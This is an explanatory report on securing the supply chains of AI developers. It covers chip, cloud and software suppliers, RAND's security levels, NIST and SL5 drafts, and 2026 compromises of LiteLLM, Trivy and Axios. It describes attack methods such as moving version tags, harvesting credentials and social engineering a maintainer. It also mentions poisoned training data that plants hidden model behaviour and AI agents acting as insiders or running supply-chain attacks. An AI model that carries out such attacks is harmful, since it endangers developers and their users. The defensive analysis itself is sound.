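# Cyber-security of AI supply chains: protecting the chip, cloud and software suppliers of AI developers

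## Who supplies AI developers, and why attackers go after them

The supply chain of an AI system is everything its developer needs but does not make: chips, servers, rented data centres, free software, data, and the work of labelling that data. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through a product, service or company the target relies on. Security specialists call the supplier's side upstream and the customer's side downstream, so someone who alters a chip at the factory is working upstream of the company that will train a model on it.

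AI developers have most reason to guard their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Training a leading model takes a great deal of money and computing time, but anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without paying for the training. Weights are also hard to inspect. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) distinguishes the things people write, such as scripts and configuration files, from the things training produces. An engineer can read a script and work out what it will do, but nobody can do that with a file of weights. Comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the supplier's can show whether the file changed in transit, but not how the supplier trained the model.

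### From chip to user

A developer might train a language model on Nvidia chips in a rented data centre. Nvidia designs these chips, called accelerators because they speed up the arithmetic of AI, but does not manufacture them. Its engineers lay out the circuits with specialised design software, chiefly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. The finished design goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Nvidia's leading accelerators. TSMC's own suppliers include ASML, a Dutch company and the only seller of the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. High-speed memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and a further step, called packaging, joins the memory and processor on a single base.

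Server makers such as Foxconn and Supermicro mount the packaged chips on boards and add network cards, drives and power supplies. Most of these parts contain firmware, the software built into a hardware component, which runs below the operating system. The firmware in one server may come from several companies. Firmware interests attackers because ordinary security tools run on top of the operating system and detect little of what happens below it, and because wiping the disk and reinstalling the operating system leaves the firmware in place.

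The servers then go to a data centre, which needs an operator. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing capacity on long contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the working notes behind the research group's estimates. A developer that rents relies on the operator's buildings, staff and administration software. Google comes closest to supplying itself. Epoch AI estimates that it held more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly in chips of its own design, but it still relies on an outside foundry to make them.

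AI developers have far more software suppliers than hardware suppliers, and many of the software suppliers have no contract with them. A program's dependencies are the pieces of outside software it needs to be built or run. Developers download them from public sites called package registries, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, and each dependency usually has dependencies of its own. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference collection of 48 open-source projects that companies use in real AI systems, from data collection through training to serving the finished model. The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Tracing those through all of their own dependencies leads to 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. No single developer runs exactly this collection, so the totals only indicate scale.

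A build pipeline, often called CI/CD, is the automated system that assembles all this software into a program, tests it and publishes it. It commonly fetches packages from public registries without anyone watching.

Developers also need data. Some comes from contractors who pay people to label examples or rank a model's answers, and much comes from the open web. Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, point out that the person who defines a dataset often stores none of it, because the dataset may be a list of items on other people's sites, whose owners may not know they are supplying anyone. Such a source can change suddenly without a new version appearing in the developer's records.

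Before release, outside testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute may get early access to the model. If the developer publishes the weights, it will probably do so on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, where developers also download other people's models. Some model file formats can carry code that runs when someone opens the file, and Cesarano and Monperrus write that in February 2024 researchers reported about a hundred such malicious models on the site. Most users reach a commercial model through the developer's website, a cloud company's catalogue or another firm's product.

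*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a white paper by the British innovation company Plexal and Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, reports a survey of 18 workshop participants, 78% of whom said their organisation had only limited or partial sight of its AI supply chain. The respondents came from carmaking, finance, defence and other fields that mostly use AI rather than build it, so the result is weak evidence of how well large AI developers know their suppliers.

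### Theft, passage and interruption

An attacker can do three kinds of harm through a supplier, and they call for different defences.

Some attackers steal what a supplier itself holds, such as a chip design, a manufacturing recipe or a customer's data. In 2025, for example, Taiwanese prosecutors charged engineers with taking secrets about TSMC's most advanced manufacturing process.

Some attackers use a supplier as a way into the AI developer. They are usually after the developer's weights, or something that leads to them. Often that is a credential, such as a password, key or token, that lets its holder into a system. It may also be a signing certificate, the cryptographic identity a company uses to mark software as its own. Customers' computers check that mark before they install an update, so a thief with the certificate can pass off a malicious program as the company's. Cesarano and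 Monperrus describe how, early in 2026, attackers published a doctored release of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many companies' language models. The release collected cloud credentials from the machines that ran it.

An attack can stop a supplier's deliveries or service. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre count a 2018 ransomware infection at TSMC among the notable attacks on the AI supply chain.

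These harms fall on different parties. A foundry that loses its manufacturing recipe bears much of the loss, so it has good reason to pay to prevent the theft. The maintainer of a small library that someone uses to steal from an AI developer may lose only reputation, even though only the maintainer could have fixed the flaw. Passage is therefore a problem of incentives as well as a technical one. Unlike the other two, interruption doesn't require the attacker to stay hidden once the machines have stopped.

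### Why suppliers are attractive targets

The most obvious reason to attack a supplier is that breaking into it may give the attacker a way into all of its customers, rather than just one AI developer. In 2020 intruders added their code to a software update from SolarWinds, an American company whose programs many governments and corporations use, and the update carried the code into thousands of networks.

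The SolarWinds customers had followed security advice to install updates promptly. Updates pass through a customer's defences because the customer already trusts the sender, and increasingly no human decides whether to let them in. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre describe build pipelines in which updates start automatically in the background, across stages that different teams or vendors maintain. Delaying updates would give others time to notice a malicious release, but would also leave known security holes open for longer.

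Suppliers also differ in how much they can spend on security. A large AI developer can pay for a security department, but a data contractor with a few dozen staff probably can't, and a volunteer who maintains a popular software library in the evenings has none. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. The attacker who planted it had spent more than two years gaining the trust of the tool's only maintainer, a volunteer.

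Then there is concentration. At several points between the chip and the user, a few firms serve nearly the whole industry.

Five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*. Nvidia is the largest. Estimates have put its share above 60%, though Google has since been gaining. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Somala and You estimate that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. All these numbers are estimates based on financial reports and press coverage. In most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges, the upper end is about twice the lower end.

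Manufacturing is even more concentrated. TSMC took a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), citing the market-research firm TrendForce. Samsung came second with 5.9%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). TSMC's share covers contract work of every grade, including simple chips for televisions, so it probably understates how much AI depends on the company, which makes the leading accelerators for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Sheh and Geappen cite Nvidia's reliance on TSMC as a textbook example of a single point of failure.

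Alternatives to TSMC are appearing. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre chips, the newest generation, to market in early 2026, before TSMC did. But those chips were processors for laptops and phones, and capacity for advanced chips is short everywhere. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) attributes much of the quarter's revenue growth to continued tight supply of the manufacturing processes that AI chips need. If a factory stopped, its customers would have nowhere else to take their orders.

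Whether cloud services are becoming more concentrated depends on what is measured. Amazon had 26% of the market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Synergy adds that young companies specialising in AI, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are eroding the shares of many established providers. But Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These findings are compatible because Synergy measures revenue from all cloud services, of which AI-specific services make up about a third, while Epoch AI measures who owns the chips, however they are used. Epoch AI's figures also end three quarters earlier.

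Concentration certainly makes a successful attack more damaging and more rewarding for the attacker, but its effect on how often attacks succeed is much less clear. TSMC and Amazon can afford better defences than a hundred small competitors could, and a customer with few suppliers has fewer of them to check. The newer cloud companies reduce dependence on the old ones, but each is one more organisation whose staff and software a developer has to trust.

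### The stages of a compromise

A typical attack by passage has five stages, and SolarWinds went through all of them.

1. The attacker enters the supplier. At SolarWinds the intruders got into the company's internal systems.
2. The attacker alters or steals something. The intruders added their own code to a network-management product while the company was assembling it.
3. The altered thing travels to customers through a channel they trust. SolarWinds published the update in the usual way, with its own signing certificate vouching for it.
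4. The code runs at the customer. Thousands of organisations installed the update.
5. The attacker uses the access. The intruders went further at only a small fraction of those organisations, the ones that interested them.

The last two stages explain why victim counts vary so much between accounts. An organisation that installed a malicious update was exposed but may have lost nothing.

Many attacks skip a stage or stop early. An attacker who steals a chip design is finished at the second stage, and a dishonest employee can skip the first. In December 2022, attackers reached users of PyTorch, one of the main tools for training AI models, without breaking into PyTorch itself. They uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI, where installers would look for the real PyTorch component it imitated. The fake package gathered data from the computers that installed it.

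Only the supplier can prevent the first two stages. A registry or hosting site may catch the third. By the fourth, the only protection left is the customer's own restrictions on what new software can do. An AI developer can limit the damage from any supplier's failure by keeping its weights on machines that its build pipeline cannot reach.

Hardly anyone sees all five stages of one attack, so the evidence is fragmented and uneven in quality. Threat models, in which analysts work out what an attacker could do, can cover attacks that have never happened, but they rest on judgement. The white paper from Plexal and the Oxford centre, for instance, draws mainly on discussion at a workshop. Case reports cover only real attacks that somebody detected and chose to disclose, and they often rely on the account of a victim with a reputation to protect. A laboratory experiment can prove that an attack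 works on particular equipment, but it usually gives the researchers access that a real attacker would first have to gain, and it cannot show that anyone has tried the attack. Measurements of the software ecosystem count thousands of weaknesses without showing how many lead to harm. Evidence about defences and rules is the hardest to interpret, because a year without reported attacks may mean that a defence worked, that nobody attacked, or that nobody noticed, and the text of a law or standard doesn't show how many companies follow it.

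## Threat models: what security analysts expect

A threat model is an analyst's account of who might attack a system, what they would want from it, which routes they could take and what would stop them. Companies use threat models to decide which defences to pay for. A developer that expects only criminals looking for quick profit can rely on good passwords and on installing software updates quickly, but one that expects a foreign intelligence service also has to consider attacks through its suppliers, including the firm that maintains its air conditioning.

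### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

All the threat models for supply chains build on an argument that Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, made in a 1984 lecture called "Reflections on Trusting Trust". Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler then translates it into a binary, the string of ones and zeros that the machine runs. Thompson asked whether someone who has read all the source code can be sure what the program does.

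Thompson described a compiler that recognises the login program and adds a secret password while translating it. The addition exists only in the binary, so someone who reads the login program's source finds nothing wrong. A careful reader could still find the trick in the compiler's own source. But programmers normally use the old version of a compiler to translate the new one, and Thompson exploited this. His compiler also recognises its own source, and adds both the password trick and this self-copying trick to the new compiler. After compiling the altered source once, Thompson could delete both tricks from it. Each later version, compiled with the one before, would still contain them, even though they appeared in no source code.

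Thompson concluded that nobody can trust code they did not write entirely themselves. He added that an attacker could hide the same kind of trick in any tool that handles programs, down to the instructions built into the processor, and that the trick gets harder to find at each lower level. An AI developer can read every line of an open-source library without learning whether the compiler, firmware or chip underneath it has been compromised.

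In 2005, the computer scientist David A. Wheeler answered Thompson by publishing a test called diverse double-compiling, which he expanded in a 2009 dissertation. The tester needs the suspect compiler's source code and a second compiler of different origin.

1. The tester translates the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. This produces a new compiler. Its binary differs from the suspect one, because different compilers translate in different ways, but it should behave identically, because it comes from the same source.
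2. The tester uses the new compiler to translate the same source again.
3. The tester compares the result, bit for bit, with the suspect binary.

If the suspect compiler has no hidden trick and originally translated itself from that source, the two binaries match exactly. If it does have one, its binary contains something the source doesn't account for, and the comparison fails. The second compiler only has to be free of the same trick, so an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in a coordinated way. Wheeler tried the test on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that another researcher had corrupted on purpose.

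A match proves only that the source and the binary correspond. Somebody still has to check the source for malicious code, and the chip that runs the test could be corrupt. The test also needs a process that gives the same output every time. Training a large AI model usually doesn't give the same output, so a customer can't check a supplier's weights by repeating the training and comparing the results, even if it could afford to.

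### RAND's attackers and security levels

Most later threat models for AI developers take their vocabulary from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). The report is based mainly on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and leading AI companies. It covers only theft of the weights, for which it lists 38 possible routes. RAND included a route if it found evidence that somebody had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases never made public.

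RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources. For each class, it defines a security level (SL), which is the protection a system needs to stop those attackers. Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What the level adds on suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Check the reputation of software before using it |
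| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort or casting a wide net | Review the security of vendors and suppliers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and dishonest employees | Keep an inventory of software, choose hardware with security in mind, and expect suppliers to be as secure as the developer |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-backed groups | Run only approved programs, built to a strict industry standard against tampering |
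| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Make software and hardware in-house, or buy only from extremely reliable sources |

The supplier requirements range from a quick check of reputation to something close to self-sufficiency. No AI developer can make its own leading chips from start to finish, so at SL5 a developer would still have to treat TSMC as one of its extremely reliable sources. RAND acknowledges that SL5 is not currently achievable and will probably require help from national security agencies.

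Three of the 38 routes are general supply-chain attacks. First, an attacker may go through the equipment and services a developer uses, such as chips, build pipelines, printers, chat programs and building wiring. RAND gives the example of the American retailer Target, where thieves came in through the heating and ventilation system and exposed the financial details of 110 million customers. Second, an attacker may tamper with outside code that the developer builds into its own. Third, an attacker may steal the developer's information or credentials from a vendor that holds them. Intruders used a credential stolen from a subcontractor to enter the systems of the US government's personnel office, and exposed tens of millions of background-check records.

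RAND lists deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain as a separate attack route, covering accelerators, data labels, AI software and models. It suggests that attackers may need less skill at finding security flaws here than in other supply-chain attacks, because AI software is new and developers have built it in a hurry.

On a scale of 1 to 5, the experts scored how feasible each attack route was for each class of attacker. Most commented on fewer than half of the routes, and the published scores are a rough centre of opinion rather than a calculated average. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking. Their answers varied widely on supply-chain attacks, physical break-ins and the recruitment of insiders, and they disagreed more about states than about criminals. The scores are therefore least reliable for attacks by states through suppliers, which matter most here.

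A later RAND report extends the method to algorithmic insights, the research ideas behind a model, and identifies 44 ways an attacker could obtain them. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so a developer can protect them by limiting how fast data leaves its machines. That limit doesn't protect insights, which can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen. A supplier's visiting engineer could memorize one. RAND still thinks practical steps can greatly reduce the risk.

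### NIST's draft on AI data centres

In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) start from the machines instead of the attacker. They compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which their employer, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), already has security guidance, and look for threats that this guidance misses. NIST published the draft in July 2026 as SP 800-239.

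Many of these threats come from sharing hardware. If the operator doesn't properly clear an accelerator's memory between customers, one customer can read what another left behind. Users, model owners and operators all have reasons to distrust one another. Firmware is another major concern, particularly in the baseboard management controller, a small computer on the server board that lets operators control the server remotely, even when it is off. An intruder who takes over this controller may be able to change how the server starts up. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as possible insiders, because they act on their own inside the data centre.

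One of their threats can arise without an attacker, when some defective chips pass the factory's tests and then produce wrong results without any error message. Guo and Tomlinson treat this as a reliability problem, but it also matters for security because a saboteur could cause occasional wrong results and pass them off as ordinary faults.

Guo and Tomlinson write that demand for AI hardware has compressed development cycles and left a supply chain that is concentrated and poorly secured. They give examples of attacks through software and shared models, but none through hardware. In their introduction, they leave the supply chain to a parallel initiative, along with staff, buildings, power and cooling. Some of their remedies would still help against a bad supplier. One is a root of trust, a hardware component that holds secret keys and authenticates the firmware at startup. Another is confidential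 computing, which runs a program in protected memory that the machine's operator should not be able to read, though researchers have broken some versions in the laboratory.

### The SL5 draft standard

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) try to turn RAND's highest security level into requirements that a company could build to. They wrote the draft, version 0.1, for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on the operation with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. The main target they consider is a developer whose models can almost do AI research without people. They want to protect research and software as well as model weights, and to stop attackers from tampering with what goes into a model.

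The draft selects security measures, known as controls, from an existing NIST catalogue and adds guidance for AI developers. Section 3.8 contains nine controls for the supply chain:

- The developer buys critical components from more than one source where the market allows it, and adds other safeguards where it doesn't.
- Contracts pass security requirements down to subcontractors, and the developer looks into suppliers as far as four or five steps upstream.
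- Before accepting a delivery of accelerators, the developer tests a sample. The chips should keep the host computer out of protected memory, reject unsigned firmware and produce valid remote attestation, a signed proof of what hardware and software they are running.
- The developer continuously assesses all suppliers against the same criteria, including security, quality and trustworthiness.
- Accelerators that handle the most sensitive models detect physical tampering and may respond by erasing their secrets.
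- Chip companies guard against tampering from design through manufacture, because someone who altered a chip there could add a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change that gets around every other protection.
- The developer inspects critical components before first use and at intervals afterwards, for example with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.
- To keep out counterfeits, the developer buys from lists of approved sellers and manufacturers.
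- The developer keeps an inventory of all its suppliers, with what each one provides and how much risk it carries.

For six of the nine, the guidance mostly refers the reader to NIST's general advice on supply-chain risk. The other three all concern accelerators. This imbalance exists because the draft is meant to list whatever takes years to prepare. A chip company has to design in security features before manufacture, so a developer that asks for them afterwards must wait for a later generation of chips.

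Testing a sample can show that a security feature works as designed, but it is a poor way to find sabotage. If an attacker altered one chip in a delivery of a thousand, a developer that tested a hundred would have a one-in-ten chance of picking it, and might still miss a change that stayed inactive during the test. The draft also requires accelerators to accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer, which keeps outsiders' code off the chip but makes the manufacturer's signing key a valuable target for theft.

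Elsewhere in the draft, Thiergart and colleagues compare outside data to a hardware component, since both can carry an attack from upstream. Under the draft, all outside data first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from the developer's internal systems, where automated filters look for harmful content, such as training examples meant to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. Anything suspicious is quarantined, and people review all of it or a sample. The developer also records which version of the filter checked which data, so that it can recheck the data when the filters improve. Thiergart and colleagues concede that existing filters are not good enough against sophisticated attackers and that SL5 may need a research breakthrough in this area.

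The draft also includes a defence for when a supplier's security has already failed. The developer keeps its most sensitive models in Weight Enclaves, groups of machines cut off from the internet, and hardware at the boundary limits how much data can leave. If the limit is low enough, copying the weights out over the network would take impractically long, even for an intruder who fully controlled the machines inside. This works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the developer legitimately needs, and if nobody has tampered with the limiting hardware.

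### The dispute over SL5

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* bases its case for SL5 on expected progress in AI. It cites predictions that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, could arrive within one to three years, with superintelligence soon after. On that view, hostile states will have strong reasons to steal or take control of such systems.

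Thiergart and colleagues argue that even if those predictions are too early, a developer that waits until it needs SL5 will get it too late, because secure buildings and chip features take years to prepare. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. They thank OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, but note that this doesn't imply endorsement.

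Developers appear to have a long way to go. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. This was an informed guess, since developers don't publish their levels, and they may have advanced since then.

The clearest doubts come from the experts RAND interviewed. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, which would make SL5 a waste of money. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state, which would make SL5 unachievable. They disagreed most about measures that would slow down work. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND doesn't attribute these views to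 individuals, so outsiders can't tell whether the objections came from company staff who would have to follow the rules or from specialists who thought the measures wouldn't work.

The SL5 draft would require each Weight Enclave to fit in one facility, and staff to carry any large transfer between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this could rule out training one model across several sites. They suggest, as a speculative alternative, that some kinds of training could work with one exchange of updates a day. Companies, however, are moving towards closely connected sites. According to Guo and Tomlinson, Microsoft is linking distant data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables to train a model together in near real time.

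### From what could happen to how often it does

A threat model can show that an attack is possible, but to decide how much to spend on preventing it, a developer also needs to know how likely it is. An example with invented numbers shows how this could be estimated. Suppose a developer has n suppliers, and each independently has a probability p of being breached in a given year. The probability that none is breached is (1−p)^n, so the probability of at least one breach is 1−(1−p)^n. With 100 suppliers and a 1% risk for each, that is about 63%. Halving either the number of suppliers or the risk for each lowers it to about 39%.

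Real suppliers share components and services, so their risks are not independent. A 2022 breach at Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, exposed as many as 366 of its customers, according to RAND. Suppose that all 100 suppliers in the illustration use the same login service, which has a 1% chance of a breach each year, and that they have no other weakness. The chance of at least one breached supplier falls from 63% to 1%, but a breach would hit all 100 at once. The average is still one breached supplier a year, so a developer that looked only at the average would miss the difference.

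Shared components also undermine backup defences. Thiergart and colleagues require traffic between sites to pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers. If each device has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that both are is 1 in 10,000. If both use the same type of chip, corrupting that chip could compromise both devices, and the chance could be close to 1 in 100. RAND's requirement of eight independent security layers at SL5 could have the same problem, since the layers may share suppliers.

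The formula also treats breaches as accidents. But a state that wants one developer's weights can try supplier after supplier until it finds a weak one, so each supplier's risk depends partly on how well the others defend themselves.

However, a breach at a supplier might not reach the developer, because an attack can stop at any stage. If only one breach in ten gets through, the 63% in the illustration falls to about 10%. None of these threat models includes an estimate of the fraction of breaches that get through, or of a supplier's yearly risk of a breach.

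RAND's scores don't give a yearly risk. They concern a single operation against an average technology company with SL1 defences, and converting them would require knowing how many operations attackers attempt. RAND argues that counting known attacks would give too low a figure, because several of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. This secrecy is a good reason to ask experts, but it also means that outsiders can't check their answers. People who spend their careers defending against states could overestimate the danger as well as underestimate it.

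The scores may also be out of date. RAND warned in 2024 that the feasibility of some attacks could change substantially. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that AI systems had carried out supply-chain attacks in its simulations. If such systems start doing work that once took a skilled team, criminals may be able to carry out attacks that RAND's experts thought only states could.

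## Case reports: malicious software packages that reached AI developers

Case reports let readers follow a particular attack from a supplier to an AI developer, but they can't show how often a breach at a supplier reaches a developer, because nobody knows how many attacks fail or go unnoticed. In 2026, attackers put malicious code into three pieces of free software that AI developers use: LiteLLM on 24 March, Axios on 31 March and TanStack on 11 May. OpenAI ran the malicious version of Axios in the pipeline that signs its Mac programs. Six weeks later, malicious code from TanStack reached the computers of two OpenAI employees.

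All three projects keep their source code on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and work on it together. GitHub also runs build pipelines through its GitHub Actions service. GitHub records each change to a project as a commit, identified by a hash, which is a long number computed from the commit's contents. People usually refer to a commit by a tag, a readable label such as a version number. Anyone with enough access to the project can move a tag to a different commit, but they can't move a hash, because different contents give a different hash.

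### Earlier attacks

The attackers of 2026 mostly reused old methods. The fake torchtriton package of December 2022 reached only people who installed PyTorch's nightly builds, which are experimental versions released daily. Python's installer looked for torchtriton on both PyTorch's own site and PyPI, and gave priority to the copy on PyPI. PyTorch then switched to pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package under that name on PyPI so that nobody could repeat the attack.

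In December 2024, attackers published four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a popular library for recognising objects in images. These versions used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. The attackers got into the project's build pipeline through its cache, which stores files so that the pipeline doesn't have to download them again for every run. After the maintainers removed the first two versions, the attackers published two more with an old publishing token that nobody had revoked.

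In September 2025, a worm (a program that spreads by itself) called Shai-Hulud appeared on npm. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for credentials. If it found a token for publishing on npm, it used the token to publish infected versions of that developer's packages, which then infected the computers of people who installed them. The worm infected hundreds of packages this way.

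Most malicious software on PyPI still arrives as a new package, often with a name similar to that of a popular one, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). A careful developer can avoid these lookalikes by checking the name, but that did not protect against the attacks of 2026, in which attackers took over packages that people already used.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

LiteLLM connects programs to many companies' AI models and needs a key for each company's service, so the computers that run it tend to hold many valuable credentials. PyPI estimates that people install it 15 to 20 million times a week.

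The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a free program that searches software for known security flaws. Many companies run Trivy automatically in their build pipelines. Aqua Security, which owns Trivy, describes the attack in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). In late February, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's own pipeline and stole an access token with broad permissions. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it missed some, and the attackers kept their access.

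On 19 March they used it to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also moved 76 of the 77 version tags on the component that runs Trivy inside GitHub Actions, so any pipeline that referenced the component by one of those tags got the attackers' code, even if the tag was for a version from years before. For each tag, the attackers copied the author, date and description of the original commit, so the project's history looked normal at a glance. The malicious code collected credentials before running the real scan, so users saw the results they expected.

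The Trivy team noticed after about three hours. Three days later the attackers got in again, published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua Security's internal code public.

LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy as a safety check. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain how this exposed the project. They run the company behind LiteLLM, and they name three weaknesses:

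- The pipeline did not ask for a particular version of Trivy, so it picked up the malicious one.
- All the steps of the pipeline shared one environment, so the scanner ran in the same place as the step that published new releases.
- The credentials for publishing to PyPI and other sites sat permanently in that environment, where any program running there could read them.

A scanner does not need a publishing credential. If LiteLLM had kept the two apart, the malicious Trivy could still have run, but it could have stolen much less. Dholakia and Jaff present this account as their current understanding, and had hired Mandiant, Google's security firm, to confirm it.

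The stolen credential let the attackers upload packages straight to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's source code. On 24 March they uploaded version 1.82.7 at 10:39 and version 1.82.8 at 10:52 (all times in this section are UTC). FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research tools, had installed the malicious package itself. Its analysis, *LiteLLM Hack*, explains that the code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy, the part that serves as a shared gateway to many models. The code in 1.82.8 ran every time Python started, and the installer is itself a Python program, so installing the package could be enough to run the code.

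Both versions collected cloud credentials, passwords, the keys engineers use to log in to other machines, and the settings files where programmers often keep keys to AI services. According to FutureSearch's first report, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), version 1.82.8 could also spread. If it was running in Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across a group of machines, it copied the whole group's secrets and tried to install a backdoor on every machine.

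FutureSearch found the malware because the attackers had made a mistake. In version 1.82.8, the malicious code started a new copy of Python, which ran the code again and started another copy, until an engineer's laptop froze. According to a later account by FutureSearch (2026), a code editor had fetched the new version six minutes after its upload, without the engineer asking for it, because the editor had started a small tool that depended on LiteLLM. The engineer investigated the frozen laptop with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and reported the package. Someone using the owner's GitHub account then closed the public warning, and hundreds of automated accounts filled the discussion with junk. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers probably controlled the owner's account.

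Reports differ on how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. FutureSearch gives 46 minutes, ending at 11:25, with 46,996 downloads. PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is the most reliable because PyPI blocked the packages and holds the records. By its timeline, nobody reported the malware until 1 hour and 19 minutes after the first upload, about half an hour after the time FutureSearch gives for the block. LiteLLM also told everyone who had installed the library between 10:39 and 16:00 that they might be affected, which is hard to reconcile with its 40-minute estimate.

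One company's pipeline may download the same package many times a day, so the number of downloads can be higher than the number of victims. The security company Corgea (2026) cites an estimate of more than 2,500 exposed organisations. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data, was one of those that reported a breach.

The malicious code in Trivy contained the name of a criminal group, TeamPCP. Aqua Security warns that someone else could have planted the name, but considers the group's involvement plausible because the code resembles its earlier tools. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces a single campaign from Trivy through several other projects to LiteLLM and then to Telnyx, a communications library that the attackers altered on 27 March.

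### Axios and OpenAI's signing certificate

Axios is a JavaScript library for requesting data from web servers. Techzine puts its downloads at over 300 million a week in *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat*. The attackers first targeted the lead maintainer, Jason Saayman. He later published an account of the attack, and Solar Designer (2026) copied the main parts to a public mailing list in *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack*.

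About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company contacted Saayman. They invited him to a Slack workspace, a private group chat, with the company's branding, channels full of its posts and what he later took to be fake profiles of its staff. They then scheduled a Microsoft Teams video meeting, where several people seemed to be present. During the meeting, he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the missing item, assuming it was related to Teams, and this gave the attackers remote control of his computer and access to his npm account.

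Saayman had two-factor login on nearly all his accounts. According to United Nations University's *When trust becomes a weapon*, this didn't protect Axios because npm also accepted a long-lived publishing token, which anyone who held it could use without logging in. Axios also had a safer way to publish, which tied each release to the project's own build pipeline, but npm used the token whenever both were present.

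On 30 March, the attackers put a new package called plain-crypto-js on npm so that it would no longer look brand-new to security scanners by the time of the attack. At 00:21 on 31 March, they published Axios 1.14.1. The security company Endor Labs compared it with the previous version and found one change, a new dependency on plain-crypto-js. Axios never used the package, but the installer fetched it and ran its installation script, which gave the attackers remote access to the computer.

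Outsiders noticed the malicious versions at around 01:00. They posted warnings on GitHub, but the attackers used Saayman's account to delete them. According to Datadog Security Labs, a second maintainer had fewer permissions than the stolen account, so he could not lock it out or stop the attackers from undoing his fixes. He contacted npm, which removed the malicious versions at 03:15. Version 1.14.1 had been available for 2 hours and 54 minutes.

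Techzine names the attackers as UNC1069, a North Korean group. Saayman was more cautious, writing that the approach mimicked one Google had already documented for this group. Others can copy a method that Google has published, so the resemblance is suggestive but not proof. In August, Amazon blamed North Korean hackers for a wider surge in attacks on open-source software, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*.

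During those three hours, a GitHub Actions workflow at OpenAI downloaded and ran version 1.14.1 of Axios. The company disclosed this on 10 April, in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026). The workflow was used to sign OpenAI's Mac programs, including the ChatGPT app and the coding tool Codex, and had access to the signing certificate.

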